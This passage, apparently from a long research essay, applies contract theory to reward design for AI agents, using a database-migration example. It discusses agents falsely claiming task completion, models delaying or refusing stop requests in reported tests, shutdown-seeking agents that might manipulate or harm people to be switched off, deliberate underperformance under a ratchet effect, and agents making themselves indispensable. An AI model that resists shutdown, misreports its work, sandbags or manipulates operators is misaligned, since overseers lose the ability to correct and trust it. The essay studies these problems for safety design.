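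The rewards in the migration example suggest why. If the agent keeps its reward for the answer whatever it confesses, it can earn 0.6 from a false claim and then more for admitting it. The developer learns what happened, but the agent still gains from the false claim. If she uses the confession to take back the 0.6, the agent will confess only if confessing earns it at least as much as it loses, so she again has to offer the floor. Confessions are therefore most useful for finding faulty tasks and checks, which the developer can then repair.

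### Paying for bad news

Economists have studied similar problems in firms. In *Is No News Bad News?* (1997), Levitt and Snyder consider an agent who learns before the principal does that a project is likely to fail. She could cancel the project if he warned her, but he will warn her only if doing so pays him at least as much as he can expect from staying quiet. Paying for bad news also makes it harder to motivate him to work, because an agent who has done little is more likely to have bad news to report.

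Suppose working hard costs a builder 1 and raises the chance that his project is sound from 40 to 80 percent. A sound project succeeds 90 percent of the time, and an unsound one 20 percent. If the owner could see halfway through whether the project was sound, she could cancel an unsound one without paying him. A bonus of 2.78 for success would then be enough to make him work hard, and she would pay 2.00 on average.

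If only the builder can see that the project is unsound, he can expect a fifth of the bonus by staying silent, so a warning must earn him at least that much. To keep him working as well, she has to raise the bonus for success to 3.57 and pay 0.71 for a warning, which raises her average payment to 2.71. The payment for a warning is like the floor on the reward for an honest stop. A developer who raises that reward may likewise have to raise the completion reward to preserve the agent's reason to work. But if the larger completion reward also applies to false claims that nobody detects, it raises the floor too. In the migration with half of the claims audited, raising the completion reward G from 1 to 1.5 raises the floor from 0.60 to 0.90 and the ceiling at the start from 0.68 to 1.18, so the workable range widens from 0.08 to 0.28.

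Levitt and Snyder also find that the principal may do better by committing to continue some projects that she would rather cancel. A cancelled project produces no result, so she loses her evidence of whether the agent worked. The developer of an AI agent has less need for this commitment because she can read the agent's commands. She can reward an honest stop only when she sees a real attempt in the record, although an agent might learn to make a few token attempts before it quits.

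Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) looks at failures that come earlier, while the agent still has time to try something else. In the model, the agent can use a familiar method or try a new one that may be better. Ordinary pay for performance favours the familiar method. The best contract for encouraging experimentation tolerates early failure, and may even reward it, while paying well for later success.

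Suppose an agent has two periods of work, and the familiar method succeeds half the time. A new method has a one in three chance of being good, in which case it succeeds nine times out of ten. Otherwise it always fails. If each success pays 1, using the familiar method twice earns an average of 1.00. Trying the new method first, and going back to the familiar one if it fails, earns 0.92. If the owner pays 2 for a success in the second period and nothing for one in the first, the familiar method still earns 1.00 but experimenting earns 1.24. The owner gains from this if she can keep using a good new method afterwards.

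A stopping reward based only on a task's final state has a similar effect, because it doesn't penalize an agent for a failed first approach if it later finds a better one. Deducting reward for each failed test would make the agent more cautious about trying an unfamiliar repair. Manso's result supports leaving out such deductions early in an episode, but it isn't a reason to increase the reward for ending the episode, because in his example of tolerance for early failure, the agent learns from the failure and keeps working.

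## What if being shut down is itself the reward?

So far the agent has chosen when to stop, but its operator may want to switch it off before it has finished. An agent rewarded only for completion would lose out if that happened. After three milestones of the migration, its expected reward is 0.92 if it carries on and zero if the operator ends the run.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how current models respond when a request to stop is inserted into a recording of an agent doing a software task. The models could check whether the request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply 0.8 to 3.6 percent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B did worst, failing to comply in 11.7 percent of command-line tests. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that the request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because it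 had not yet submitted its finished repair. On the command-line tasks, the most common reason models gave was that the request looked suspicious, so unfinished work explains only some of the failures.

### A locked off switch

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes the opposite incentive, an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Shutting down then earns the same large reward whatever the agent has achieved, so it would normally quit before attempting the task. To prevent this, the developer makes shutdown hard to reach, for example by locking the off switch in a safe protected by cryptographic codes and offering access in exchange for completed tasks. The AI then has to do the tasks unless it learns to break the codes, in which case it would open the safe and switch itself off, with no reason to hack anything else.

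In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson argue that the goal of being shut down is easier to specify than one tied to human values. A developer could define shutdown as computing use below some threshold, and give the AI a large reward in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. The same goal would suit any task. But she would still have to specify the task to decide when the AI has earned access to the button. A reader of their draft pointed out that most of the usual difficulties of alignment therefore remain. For the migration, the developer would need the same checks on the schema and the data as before.

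Training might also produce a slightly different goal, such as pressing the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an AI with this goal might disable the button so that it can press it without shutting down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a related problem with rewards learned from people's choices, which tend to reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. If steps towards shutdown earn a reward, the AI may stay on to keep collecting it. The paper cites the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder that leads towards a key, and stayed there.

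Shutdown also has no clear meaning for software that runs as many copies. Another reader of the draft asked whether it would mean ending one copy, stopping the program that coordinates them, or erasing the model's weights everywhere. Goldstein and Robinson replied that an agent with a running memory could count as shut down once it stops adding to that memory. In the published version, they warn that an AI that regards all similar models as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure they are all off.

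Goldstein and Robinson's argument about resources is stronger. An AI whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it has a reason to go on counting them or making more. They call this entrenchment. An AI whose goal is to shut down can't entrench after it succeeds, and while it is still running, it can be certain that it hasn't succeeded yet.

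An AI that is rewarded for being shut down, and expects only one chance at it, might first disable anyone who could interfere. Goldstein and Robinson answer that this would be risky for the AI, because people might respond by blocking its shutdown. They add that people could also respond by letting it shut down at once. These two answers conflict, because threatening people carries no risk for the AI if they respond by giving it what it wants.

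The third claimed benefit is that the goal acts as a tripwire. An AI that develops a dangerous ability shuts down, which removes the threat and alerts the developer. This works only if the ability lets the AI reach shutdown. A safe with codes detects hacking, but it would not detect skill at manipulating people unless the AI could also talk someone into opening the safe. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the tripwire doesn't help much with an AI that hides its real goal during testing, or one whose goal later changes.

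### Negative rewards

Goldstein and Robinson suggest that a developer could build the goal more deeply into the reward, using a result from *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016). Martin and colleagues study AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, and related agents. The probabilities that such an agent gives to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing part as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, for example, the agent expects to die with probability 0.1. Dying is worth exactly 0 because no rewards arrive after it.

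An agent that knows its environment will avoid or seek death depending on the sign of its rewards. If they all lie between 0 and 1, any action with positive expected reward is better than certain death, so the agent avoids dying. If they are all negative, staying alive is always worth less than death, which is worth 0, so the agent takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

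Because the value of death stays at 0, adding a constant to every reward can turn an agent that seeks death into one that avoids it, even though this doesn't usually change what an agent prefers. The always-negative and always-positive scores that Jena and colleagues studied create the same two incentives.

An agent that has to learn about its environment can't learn from its own death, so it becomes more confident that it is safe each time it survives. Suppose an agent starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that its off switch works one time in ten and a 50 percent chance that it never works. After 20 failed presses, it thinks there is only an 11 percent chance that the switch works at all. With each failure, an agent that wants to shut down has more reason to look for another way to do it, so an unreliable switch could be worse than a difficult lock.

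Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could lead an agent to destroy itself once it became competent enough, before it made itself more intelligent. They caution that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and that giving it a safe way to end would be a significant design challenge. No computer can run the agents in their proofs, and real agents may behave differently.

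### Every cheaper route competes with the work

In Goldstein and Robinson's proposal, the milestones of a task are the price of the only thing the agent wants. The agent will pay that price only if it can't get shutdown more cheaply. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to the agent and every action, honest or not, costs it 0.02. The migration takes 16 attempts on average, so any other route that takes fewer is better for the agent:

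| Route to shutdown | Chance that one attempt works | Average attempts | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the migration | 25% per milestone | 16 | 0.68 |
| Falsely claim completion | 10% | 10 | 0.80 |
| Persuade an operator to switch it off | 20% | 5 | 0.90 |
| Misbehave until someone switches it off | 50% | 2 | 0.96 |

Harder tasks make this worse because they make the honest route harder but not the other routes. Audits of completion claims would have to happen before the developer opens the safe, because an agent that has already shut down can't be penalized.

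In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson replied that manipulation would do no significant harm, because its only result would be that the AI shuts down and the developer could then start again with another. A reader objected that the harm would come before the shutdown. If causing damage is the quickest way to get people to shut it down, the AI gains by causing damage, and may gain more by causing more. Another reader suggested that people commit to giving in immediately to any plausible threat. The first reader replied that an AI that wants to make staples has a reason not to threaten people, because they might switch it off, but an AI that wants to shut down would welcome that response.

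The published version treats manipulation as a problem of designing the environment, but says the AI may be less useful than people would like. It proposes a "slow shutdown" for an AI that misbehaves, which cuts its computing power until it can't manipulate anyone or hasten its own shutdown. The draft also discussed two off switches, one for a "happy" shutdown that the AI wants and one for a "sad" shutdown that it wants to avoid.

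Both ideas make an emergency shutdown worth less to the agent than one it has earned. If it is worth too little, though, the agent has a reason to resist it, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve. Suppose provoking people takes two actions on average, as in the table above. The agent then has no reason either to provoke an emergency shutdown or to resist one if its value lies within these limits:

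| Milestones reached | Expected from carrying on | Value of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.68–0.72 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76–0.80 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84–0.88 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.92–0.96 |

No single value works at every stage, and the range that works at each stage is only as wide as what the agent loses by provoking people. The developer would therefore have to track the agent's prospects closely and adjust the value as the agent progressed. This resembles a 2015 proposal by Soares and colleagues, which balances an agent's goals so that it is indifferent to whether someone presses its off switch. Goldstein and Robinson reject that approach partly because they think such a precise balance would be hard to train.

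They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test a development process, then deploying AIs with ordinary goals. This avoids the loss of usefulness, but, as they acknowledge, the deployed AIs would not have the tripwire.

### Shutdown first, work second

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea as a failsafe to add to other safety methods. The AI's first goal could be to get shut down, with useful work as a second goal if it fails at the first. Or shutdown could be its only goal, and the developer could promise to shut it down if it does a reasonable job. The second version depends on whether the AI expects people to keep that promise.

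The two versions differ in how long the AI spends looking for a way out. In the migration, breaking the lock at the start would save the agent 0.32 worth of work. With a promised shutdown, an attempt that takes 0.02 worth of work is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is more than one in sixteen. If the agent thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the lock can be broken, and that each attempt on a breakable lock works one time in four, it gives up after three failures and starts on the migration. If shutdown takes strict priority over work, however, the agent keeps trying as long as it sees any chance of success. Conitzer expects that designers can arrange things so that an AI soon does better by giving up.

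His design puts the AI inside two sandboxes, which are barriers between a program and the rest of the world, with the off switch between them. The inner barrier is weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability would break it, and the outer one is as strong as possible. To detect manipulation, for example, the developer could set puzzles that involve working out what other people are thinking but are easier than manipulating a real person. To detect internet access, she could set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it.

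Conitzer worries that a powerful AI might shut down ungracefully, for example by blowing up the world, creating other AIs to make sure it stays off, or delaying while it makes conditions more favourable. If its goal is only to press its shutdown button, it may find a way to do so without shutting down, and if its goal is only to shut down, it may find a destructive way. He suggests giving it the goal of shutting down by pressing the button, and combining this with research on limiting an AI's side effects.

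Imperfect training could also defeat the design. An AI that had earlier learned to complete every objective might delay its shutdown to finish the second goal, possibly by making major changes in the world. The responses to Biyani and colleagues' stop requests suggest that this could happen with agents previously rewarded for completing tasks.

Even an AI that works as intended could become a problem if people came to depend on it, because it might do useful work for years and then find a way to get shut down. Conitzer therefore prefers locks that an AI either opens immediately or never opens. Such locks would also limit the time the AI wastes trying to open them.

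He gives an informal proof that the method would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI, under four strong assumptions. Every dangerous set of abilities must lie above a weaker set that is enough to break the inner barrier. Developers must test an AI between those two levels before building anything stronger, that AI must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop. The last assumption may be the hardest to meet, because a developer whose AI keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the barrier instead.

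### No preference about when the run ends

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, never tries to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A shutdown-seeking agent fails the second requirement by design. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) says such agents are unlikely to be very useful, though he cites Goldstein and Robinson for the opposite view. The easy routes in the migration example support his view for long tasks, unless the developer can close them all.

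Thornley proved that agents meeting some ordinary conditions of rational choice will rarely be neutral about whether the button is pressed. If an agent values a short run and a long run exactly equally, the slightest improvement to either one makes the agent prefer it. The narrow ranges for an emergency shutdown illustrate the same difficulty. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent never prefers a long run to a short one, or a short run to a long one, however good either becomes.

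In his example, an agent makes paperclips and can pay one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| Choice | If shut down early | If shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares its choices separately for each run length, and allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at both lengths. It therefore allows shutdown, even though its goal has nothing to do with what people want. The argument only works if resisting loses the agent some paperclips, because all a neutral agent refuses to do is give up paperclips to change how long it runs.

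Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents this way by lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. They also gave two trained language models the option of paying to influence when shutdown occurs, which their training had not included. The average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. After training, paying was almost never the most likely choice, but a fully neutral agent would never pay.

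Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality can make an agent much less useful. In his example, an agent has two steps to collect coins on a grid and can press a button that adds three more steps. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins, while a neutral one does so only half the time. The loss grows without limit as the longer run offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues found that their trained grid agents were 11 to 18 percent more useful than conventionally trained ones. But their measure compares an agent only with the best possible run of the same length, so it leaves out the loss Thorstad describes.

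A developer who wanted a neutral agent would also have to separate finishing a task from shutting down. If calling "finish" ended the run, the agent would have no preference between completing the migration in 16 steps and handing in nothing after two, and no stopping reward could change that. The developer could instead let the run continue after the agent hands in its work, so that only the operator's decision changes the run's length. The stopping reward would then still affect when the agent finishes, without giving it a reason to interfere with the off switch.

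## What if the terms change after the work is done?

An AI that works in exchange for being shut down depends on its developer to keep the bargain. Once the AI has finished the work, the developer has what she wanted and might prefer to give it another job. Builders and their customers face the same problem, which economists call hold-up. One side spends money or effort it can't get back, and the other uses this to force better terms.

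### A printing press that is expensive to move

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses a printing press to illustrate the problem. The press's owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day, spread over its life, and another $1,500 a day to run, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the best offer from any other publisher nearby is $3,500 a day. The first publisher can then claim that business is bad and cut the price to just above $3,500. The owner's best option is to accept, at a loss of almost $2,000 a day.

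The press owner can also hold up the publisher by inventing breakdowns and demanding more money, since a newspaper can't wait for a new press. Klein and colleagues note that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally don't, because they can plan further ahead and use presses anywhere in the country.

The danger is costly even if nobody breaks a promise, because both sides may take precautions. A publisher might pay for a standby press, or the press owner might choose a less specialised machine that he could rent to others. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, describes how investing in specialised equipment removes competition. Many firms may bid for a job at first, but once the winner has made the investment, the two sides depend on each other. He considers Boeing's decision to buy the fuselage of its 787 airliner from an outside supplier a serious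 mistake for this reason.

A more detailed contract would help, but no contract covers everything. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), whoever owns an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. If a publisher wants an extra print run that the contract doesn't mention, the owner of the press can charge for agreeing to it. In the model, the two sides always reach an efficient agreement, so they never miss a print run worth doing. The harm comes earlier, because each side chooses its investments knowing that the other may take part of the gain. Transferring the press to the publisher would change whose investment suffers, but some distortion would remain.

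### Two stages of work

Suppose a job has two stages that cost the agent 30 each, and the finished result is worth 100 to the owner. If they agree on a price only after the work is done, the agent has already spent his 60, so that cost no longer affects the bargaining. An even split of the 100 gives him 50, less than he spent. He can see this in advance, so he never starts, although the job would have produced a net gain of 40.

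An enforceable promise of 35 for each verified stage solves the problem. The agent earns 70 for work that costs him 60, and the owner keeps 30.

Paying everything in advance puts the owner at risk instead. Once the agent has the 70, he could leave or refuse to start without more money. The work would still produce a gain of 40, so an even split would give him another 80 to cover his costs and half the gain. The owner would then have paid 150 for something worth 100.

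They could also wait until the first stage is done and then agree on an enforceable price for the second. Spending another 30 then produces a result worth 100, a gain of 70. If nobody else can finish the job, splitting that gain evenly means the agent is paid 65, which is the second-stage cost of 30 plus half the gain. That is just enough to make the whole job worthwhile. But if a newcomer would do the second stage for 40, keeping the original agent saves only 10, and splitting that saving evenly gives the agent 35 for both stages.

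| When they set the price | Agent's total pay | Agent's gain | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| After both stages | 50 | −10 | 50 |
| Before the work, at 35 for each verified stage | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| Before the work, but the agent takes 70 in advance and then demands more | 150 | 90 | −50 |
| Between the stages, if nobody else can finish | 65 | 5 | 35 |
| Between the stages, if a newcomer would finish for 40 | 35 | −25 | 65 |

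If the owner has promised 35 for each stage, the newcomer has the opposite effect and protects the owner. The promise protects the agent, but without a newcomer, an agent who has collected the first 35 can threaten to quit and bargain the second payment up to 65, which leaves the owner with nothing. If a newcomer could replace him, bargaining again would get him the same 35 that she already promised.

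### Paying for a venture in stages

Hart and Moore (1991), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, study an entrepreneur who borrows money for a project but can walk away at any time. In one example, the project earns 10 in each period he works, and its equipment is worth nothing without him. He can credibly promise the lender 8 of the first period's earnings, because she can seize all 10 if he doesn't pay. But he can't credibly promise her 8 of the next period's earnings, because when that period begins, he can threaten to leave and bargain her share down to 5.

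A lender who expects this will limit how much the entrepreneur can owe her, so some profitable projects never get funded. She is safer if the equipment is durable and useful to other people, because she can take it over if he leaves. Hart and Moore show that more durable equipment lets the entrepreneur repay the loan later.

In *Staged Financing* (Neher, 1999), the investor pays in stages for the same reason. If she paid everything at the start, the entrepreneur could later force her to accept a smaller share. When she pays in stages, the early payments help create something of value that secures the later ones. For example, a working prototype might let another engineer, like the newcomer who would finish for 40, continue the project.

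*The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) distinguishes two ways of staging an investment. Milestone financing sets the conditions for later payments in the first contract, while round financing leaves each payment to a new negotiation. The paper examines contracts from 464 financing rounds in 290 German firms between 1991 and 2004. Investors used staging in 70 percent of the cases with enough information. Of the staged cases, 59 percent used only rounds, 17 percent used only milestones and 24 percent used both.

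The contracts relied more on milestones when the entrepreneur was likely to have little bargaining power later. This fits the example, where waiting to agree on the second price harms an agent whom the owner can easily replace. But milestones were practical only if the two sides could predict how the product would develop. Typical milestones include a prototype, a set number of patents or a set level of revenue, which both sides can verify. If nobody can verify that a stage is complete, a promise to pay for it is hard to enforce.

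Bienz and Hirsch also cite a model in which entrepreneurs manipulate information to avoid losing their funding at the next stage. Staging therefore reduces hold-up but gives entrepreneurs a reason to exaggerate their progress. Milestone rewards give an AI agent a similar reason.

### When the sponsor can't bring herself to cancel

A sponsor can also fail to carry out a threat to stop paying. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, consider a bank that can't distinguish good projects from poor ones until it has paid for the first period. Suppose every project returns 100, but a good one needs one payment of 60 and a poor one needs two, so the poor one loses 20 overall. Once the bank has made the first payment, another 60 will bring in 100, so it pays again.

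Entrepreneurs with poor projects apply only because they expect the bank to continue funding them rather than cancel. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, a term from János Kornai's work on socialist economies, where firms knew the state would cover their losses.

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the money between two banks. The first bank can't afford the second payment, so it has to offer another bank part of the return. The first bank then has less to gain from supervising the project, and the second bank can't see how well the first supervises it. With less supervision, the expected return might fall from 100 to 50. Nobody would pay 60 for that, so the threat to cancel becomes credible. But the same arrangement can prevent banks from funding slow projects that would be very profitable.

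Feng and colleagues model projects with setbacks and find that even the best contract produces some overruns. A late or expensive project therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the sponsor lacked resolve. The famous overruns they list include the Sydney Opera House, which took ten years longer than planned and exceeded its budget by 1,400 percent.

Suppose a project needs ten weeks of uninterrupted progress, and the contractor reports a setback with four weeks left. Under the best contract, the sponsor extends the time left to ten weeks with probability 0.4 and otherwise cancels. The contractor still has four weeks on average, but the project may now run late. If setbacks come once every ten weeks on average and the sponsor initially allows ten weeks, the formulas give a 37 percent chance of finishing on time, a 34 percent chance of cancellation within ten weeks, and a 29 percent chance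 of running over.

The sponsor would rather extend the project than cancel it, as long as the contractor will keep working. But if she always extended it, he could shirk and report setbacks forever. Feng and colleagues find that a sponsor who can't commit to the random choice must let the contractor shirk after some extensions. He shirks just often enough that she gains nothing by extending instead of cancelling. In the ten-week example, this reduces her expected gain from the project by 37 percent.

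### Terms that change during training

Classical hold-up does not arise within one training episode. The developer sets the reward rule in advance, and software applies it without bargaining. The agent can end the episode, but it can't take its work to another developer or demand a higher reward.

The reward may still be too small. If the work reduces an agent's reward by 0.6 and completion earns only 0.5, the agent does better by quitting, like the contractor who expects 50 for work that costs 60. The developer can fix this by raising the completion reward, and the agent doesn't have to trust a promise. If the verifier is another model, it may score good work too low, but unlike the publisher who pays less for the press, it gains nothing by doing so.

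A soft budget can arise within an episode if the software gives an agent another 40 steps whenever it asks. The agent can then learn by trial and error that the software does not enforce its first limit, without predicting what anyone will decide. A developer can avoid this by making the software enforce the limit or follow a fixed rule for extensions. Keeping to the limit is harder for a user who has already paid for hours of work and believes that a few more will finish the job.

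Developers also change their graders between training rounds. If agents have learned to pass a row-count check with garbled data, the developer might start comparing the contents of the tables. Work that earned a reward of 1 in the previous round would then earn 0. This change doesn't take back the earlier reward. If the training objective covers only the current episode, the possibility of a stricter grader later also gives the agent no reason to work less now.

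The change would resemble hold-up only if the agent anticipated it and acted to protect rewards in later rounds. Economists call a similar problem among workers the ratchet effect. If a worker who beats this year's target gets a higher one next year, he has a reason to hold back now. An AI agent would have the same incentive if it expected good results to bring stricter graders and had a goal that extended beyond the current episode. A developer might then think the agent lacked ability when it was deliberately holding back.

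### Promises to a deployed AI

Hold-up fits better when a developer promises a deployed AI something in return for its work. One version of Conitzer's proposal promises to shut the AI down after it does a reasonable job. Suppose the agent values shutdown at 1 and expects the migration to take 0.32 worth of effort. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance the developer will keep her promise, it expects a net gain of 0.48, compared with 0.68 if it fully trusts her. If it puts the chance below 32 percent, the migration isn't worth starting. Distrust also makes breaking the lock more attractive, because that route doesn't depend on her promise.

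Because shutdown can't be split into instalments, the developer could split the job instead, shutting down one copy of the agent after each milestone and starting another for the next. Each copy would then risk effort worth only 0.08 on average, so an 8 percent chance that she keeps her promise to shut it down would be enough to make the work worthwhile. This works only if the agent counts the end of its own run as shutdown, even though other copies continue.

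Conitzer worries that people may want to keep using an AI instead of shutting it down. A developer who has already paid to train the AI is tempted to continue, much as the bank is after making its first payment.

Williamson discusses several ways to make promises credible, including a good reputation, audits and hostages, which are valuable things a party loses if it breaks its word. He also mentions Mesopotamian treaties from around 1750 BC in which people called down curses on themselves, to take effect if they failed to send troops.

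A developer's reputation for keeping promises helps only if the AI can learn whether she kept earlier ones. She controls much of the information the AI receives, so she could hide the promises she broke. Williamson describes a similar problem when a company buys its supplier and promises to let the supplier's division keep its earnings. The buyer then controls the accounts and can shift the profits to itself. Courts also refuse to settle ordinary disputes between two divisions of the same company, and an AI agent can't take its developer to court either.

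A developer could make her promise more credible by giving an independent organisation control of the off switch, with instructions to use it once the work passes its checks. She could also let the organisation publish a record of the promises she has kept and broken. Software could carry out the shutdown automatically, but this would reassure the agent only if it had reason to believe she couldn't change the software later.

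Conitzer's case for promised shutdown includes no experiments on how models respond to promises. Researchers could test this by training agents to seek a particular outcome, then promising them that outcome in return for finished work. They could vary the record of past promises each agent sees and compare how much work the agents do. A control group that saw the same records but received no promise would help separate the effect of trust from the records' other effects.

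### Depending on half-finished work

Users can face hold-up even if the AI agent has no interest in payment. Suppose a company hires an AI provider for the database migration. Halfway through, both the old and new databases are in use, and only the provider's agent has a record of what it has moved. The agreed price for the rest is 30, but another provider would charge 55 because its agent would have to reconstruct that record. The first provider can therefore raise its price by almost 25. As with the printing press, the amount at risk is the difference between the agreed price and the next best offer.

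The provider gains from this, though the model may not. But an agent that earns a small reward for every step it stays active could also gain by leaving the work in a state where only it can finish. Users may then keep extending its budget because stopping would waste what they have already spent.

Users who depend on a shutdown-seeking AI would also be at risk if it managed to switch itself off. Conitzer notes that they might return to an older, less capable version, but that version might be able to shut itself down too if the first AI did so using a newly published discovery.

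A company can reduce the risk in a single job by choosing milestones at which someone else could take over. If a clear handover lowers the other provider's price from 55 to 35, the first provider can gain only 5 by renegotiating. The handover also needs checking, because the tickets that agents filed in ImpasseBench often left out work they had done. For the migration, the verifier could count a milestone as reached only if the agent provides a record of which tables have moved and the verifier confirms that a second agent can continue from it.

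## Do results about paid workers hold for training?

A provider that raises its price halfway through a job is a business, and contract theory describes it well. A model in training fits the theory less closely, because it has no use for money, can't turn down the job and usually never sees the terms. Some economic results depend on these features of a paid worker and others don't:

| Assumption about a paid worker | What happens in training | What loses its force | What remains |
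|---|---|---|---|
| Pay costs the principal money | Reward is free, but computing and checking are not | Ending good projects early to save on pay | Honest endings must earn more than false ones |
| The worker can refuse the job | The agent can't refuse, but it can stop at once | The lowest wage he would accept | The reward must rise enough with progress |
| The principal can't charge the worker | The developer can set negative rewards | Rents due to limited liability | Fines also hit good work that an audit wrongly fails |
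| The worker knows the terms and picks his best option | Updates strengthen behaviour that the agent has tried | Threats that nobody ever has to carry out | The direction in which rewards push |
| The principal can't watch the work | The developer can record every action but not check every result | Milestones that serve only to detect shirking | Audits |

### When reward costs nothing

Much of contract theory is about the trade-off between better work and higher pay. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study a customer who gives maths questions to a contractor, who chooses between a small and a large language model and decides how many tokens to use. The customer sees only how many answers are right, and pays the contractor a share of their value. For a choice between two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models, their formulas imply that the customer should offer about 37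 percent, the smallest share at which the contractor uses the larger model. The contractor then gets about 70 percent of the answers right. Offering the full value would raise this to 78 percent but leave the customer with nothing.

If paying a worker cost an employer nothing, she would offer the full value of the work. A training reward involves no payment of money, so *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* includes no term for payments in the designer's objective. Tokens still cost money, so a reward larger than the value of the work would make the agent use too many of them.

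Results that come only from saving on pay don't hold for training. For example, the owner in Green and Taylor's model sets early deadlines to limit what she must pay the worker, and a developer has no such reason to set them.

Checking is still expensive in training. Sreenivas and Larson show that if the customer checks every result at a fixed cost, this cost affects whether she should delegate but not the share she should offer. Choosing rewards is harder for a developer who audits only some episodes, because the rewards determine how many audits she needs. The audit formulas still apply, because they depend on what the agent gains from each way an episode can end, not on what the reward costs the developer.

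### Refusing the job and paying fines

An employer has to offer a worker at least as much as the worker could get elsewhere. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, point out that this condition becomes unnecessary if the agent can end the work at any step and receive zero. An AI agent that can call "finish" at its first step is in the same position. But its alternative is the stopping reward S(0), which is set by the developer rather than by other employers.

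Yılmaz and colleagues also simulated small problems in which the agent was wrong about the effects of its actions. The principal had to promise this agent larger payments than a well-informed one, but she paid less in the end because the agent overestimated what it would earn. In the database migration, an agent that believes one attempt in ten will succeed, instead of one in four, needs a promised increase of 0.20 per milestone instead of 0.08. Training depends less on such beliefs, because the updates use the rewards the agent actually receives.

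The developer can choose whether to apply limited liability, since she can give a negative reward even to an agent that owns nothing. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* keeps every reward between zero and a maximum and compares this to limited liability, though its reason for the limits is different. Large rewards can move a model so far from its original behaviour that it scores well while giving worse answers.

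### Training strengthens only what the agent tries

A worker who reads that he will receive severance for an honest report can act on this before anyone has been paid. A policy in training has to produce an honest report by chance first, and the algorithm then makes that behaviour more likely if it scored well. If the policy never stops and reports honestly, a reward for doing so can't affect it.

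If an agent stops honestly once in 1,000 attempts and the algorithm samples eight attempts at each task, only about one group in 125 contains an honest stop to learn from. Hochberg's simulated network had this problem when it learned to cheat before the reward for reports arrived. Before training, a developer can make honest stops more common by showing the agent examples or giving it a tool for reporting obstacles, like the ticket tool in ImpasseBench.

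Penalties have the same limitation. In many economic models, a threat works because everyone foresees it, so nobody has to carry it out. In training, a penalty can change the agent's behavior only after the agent has made false claims and audits have caught some of them.

Many developers also penalise a policy for drifting from the model it started as. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* gives the best policy under this penalty. The new probability of each response is proportional to

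old probability × exp(reward/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. In the paper's example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent. With β = 1 and rewards of 1 and 2, the neutral answer rises only to 23 percent. With rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69 percent.

The same formula applies to an agent that can't finish its task and must choose between an honest stop and a false claim. With β = 0.05, the share of honest stops after training depends on how much more they earn and how common they were before:

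| Share of honest stops before training | They earn 0.05 more | They earn 0.2 more | They earn 0.4 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% | 75% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This changes the earlier advice to reward an honest stop slightly more than a false claim. A small difference is enough for an agent that always picks the ending with the highest reward, but a policy that training keeps close to its starting point needs a larger one. Auditing more claims increases the difference without encouraging the agent to quit early.

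### Why adding a constant changes nothing

GRPO turns each attempt's reward r into a score by comparing it with the rest of its group:

(r − group average)/(group standard deviation).

A positive score makes the behaviour in that attempt more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. Adding 5 to every reward also adds 5 to the average and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so every score stays the same. Adding a constant also changes nothing in the formula with β, because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor. Similarly, in Sreenivas and Larson's model, a fixed fee affects whether the contractor accepts the job, but not which model he uses or how many tokens he spends.

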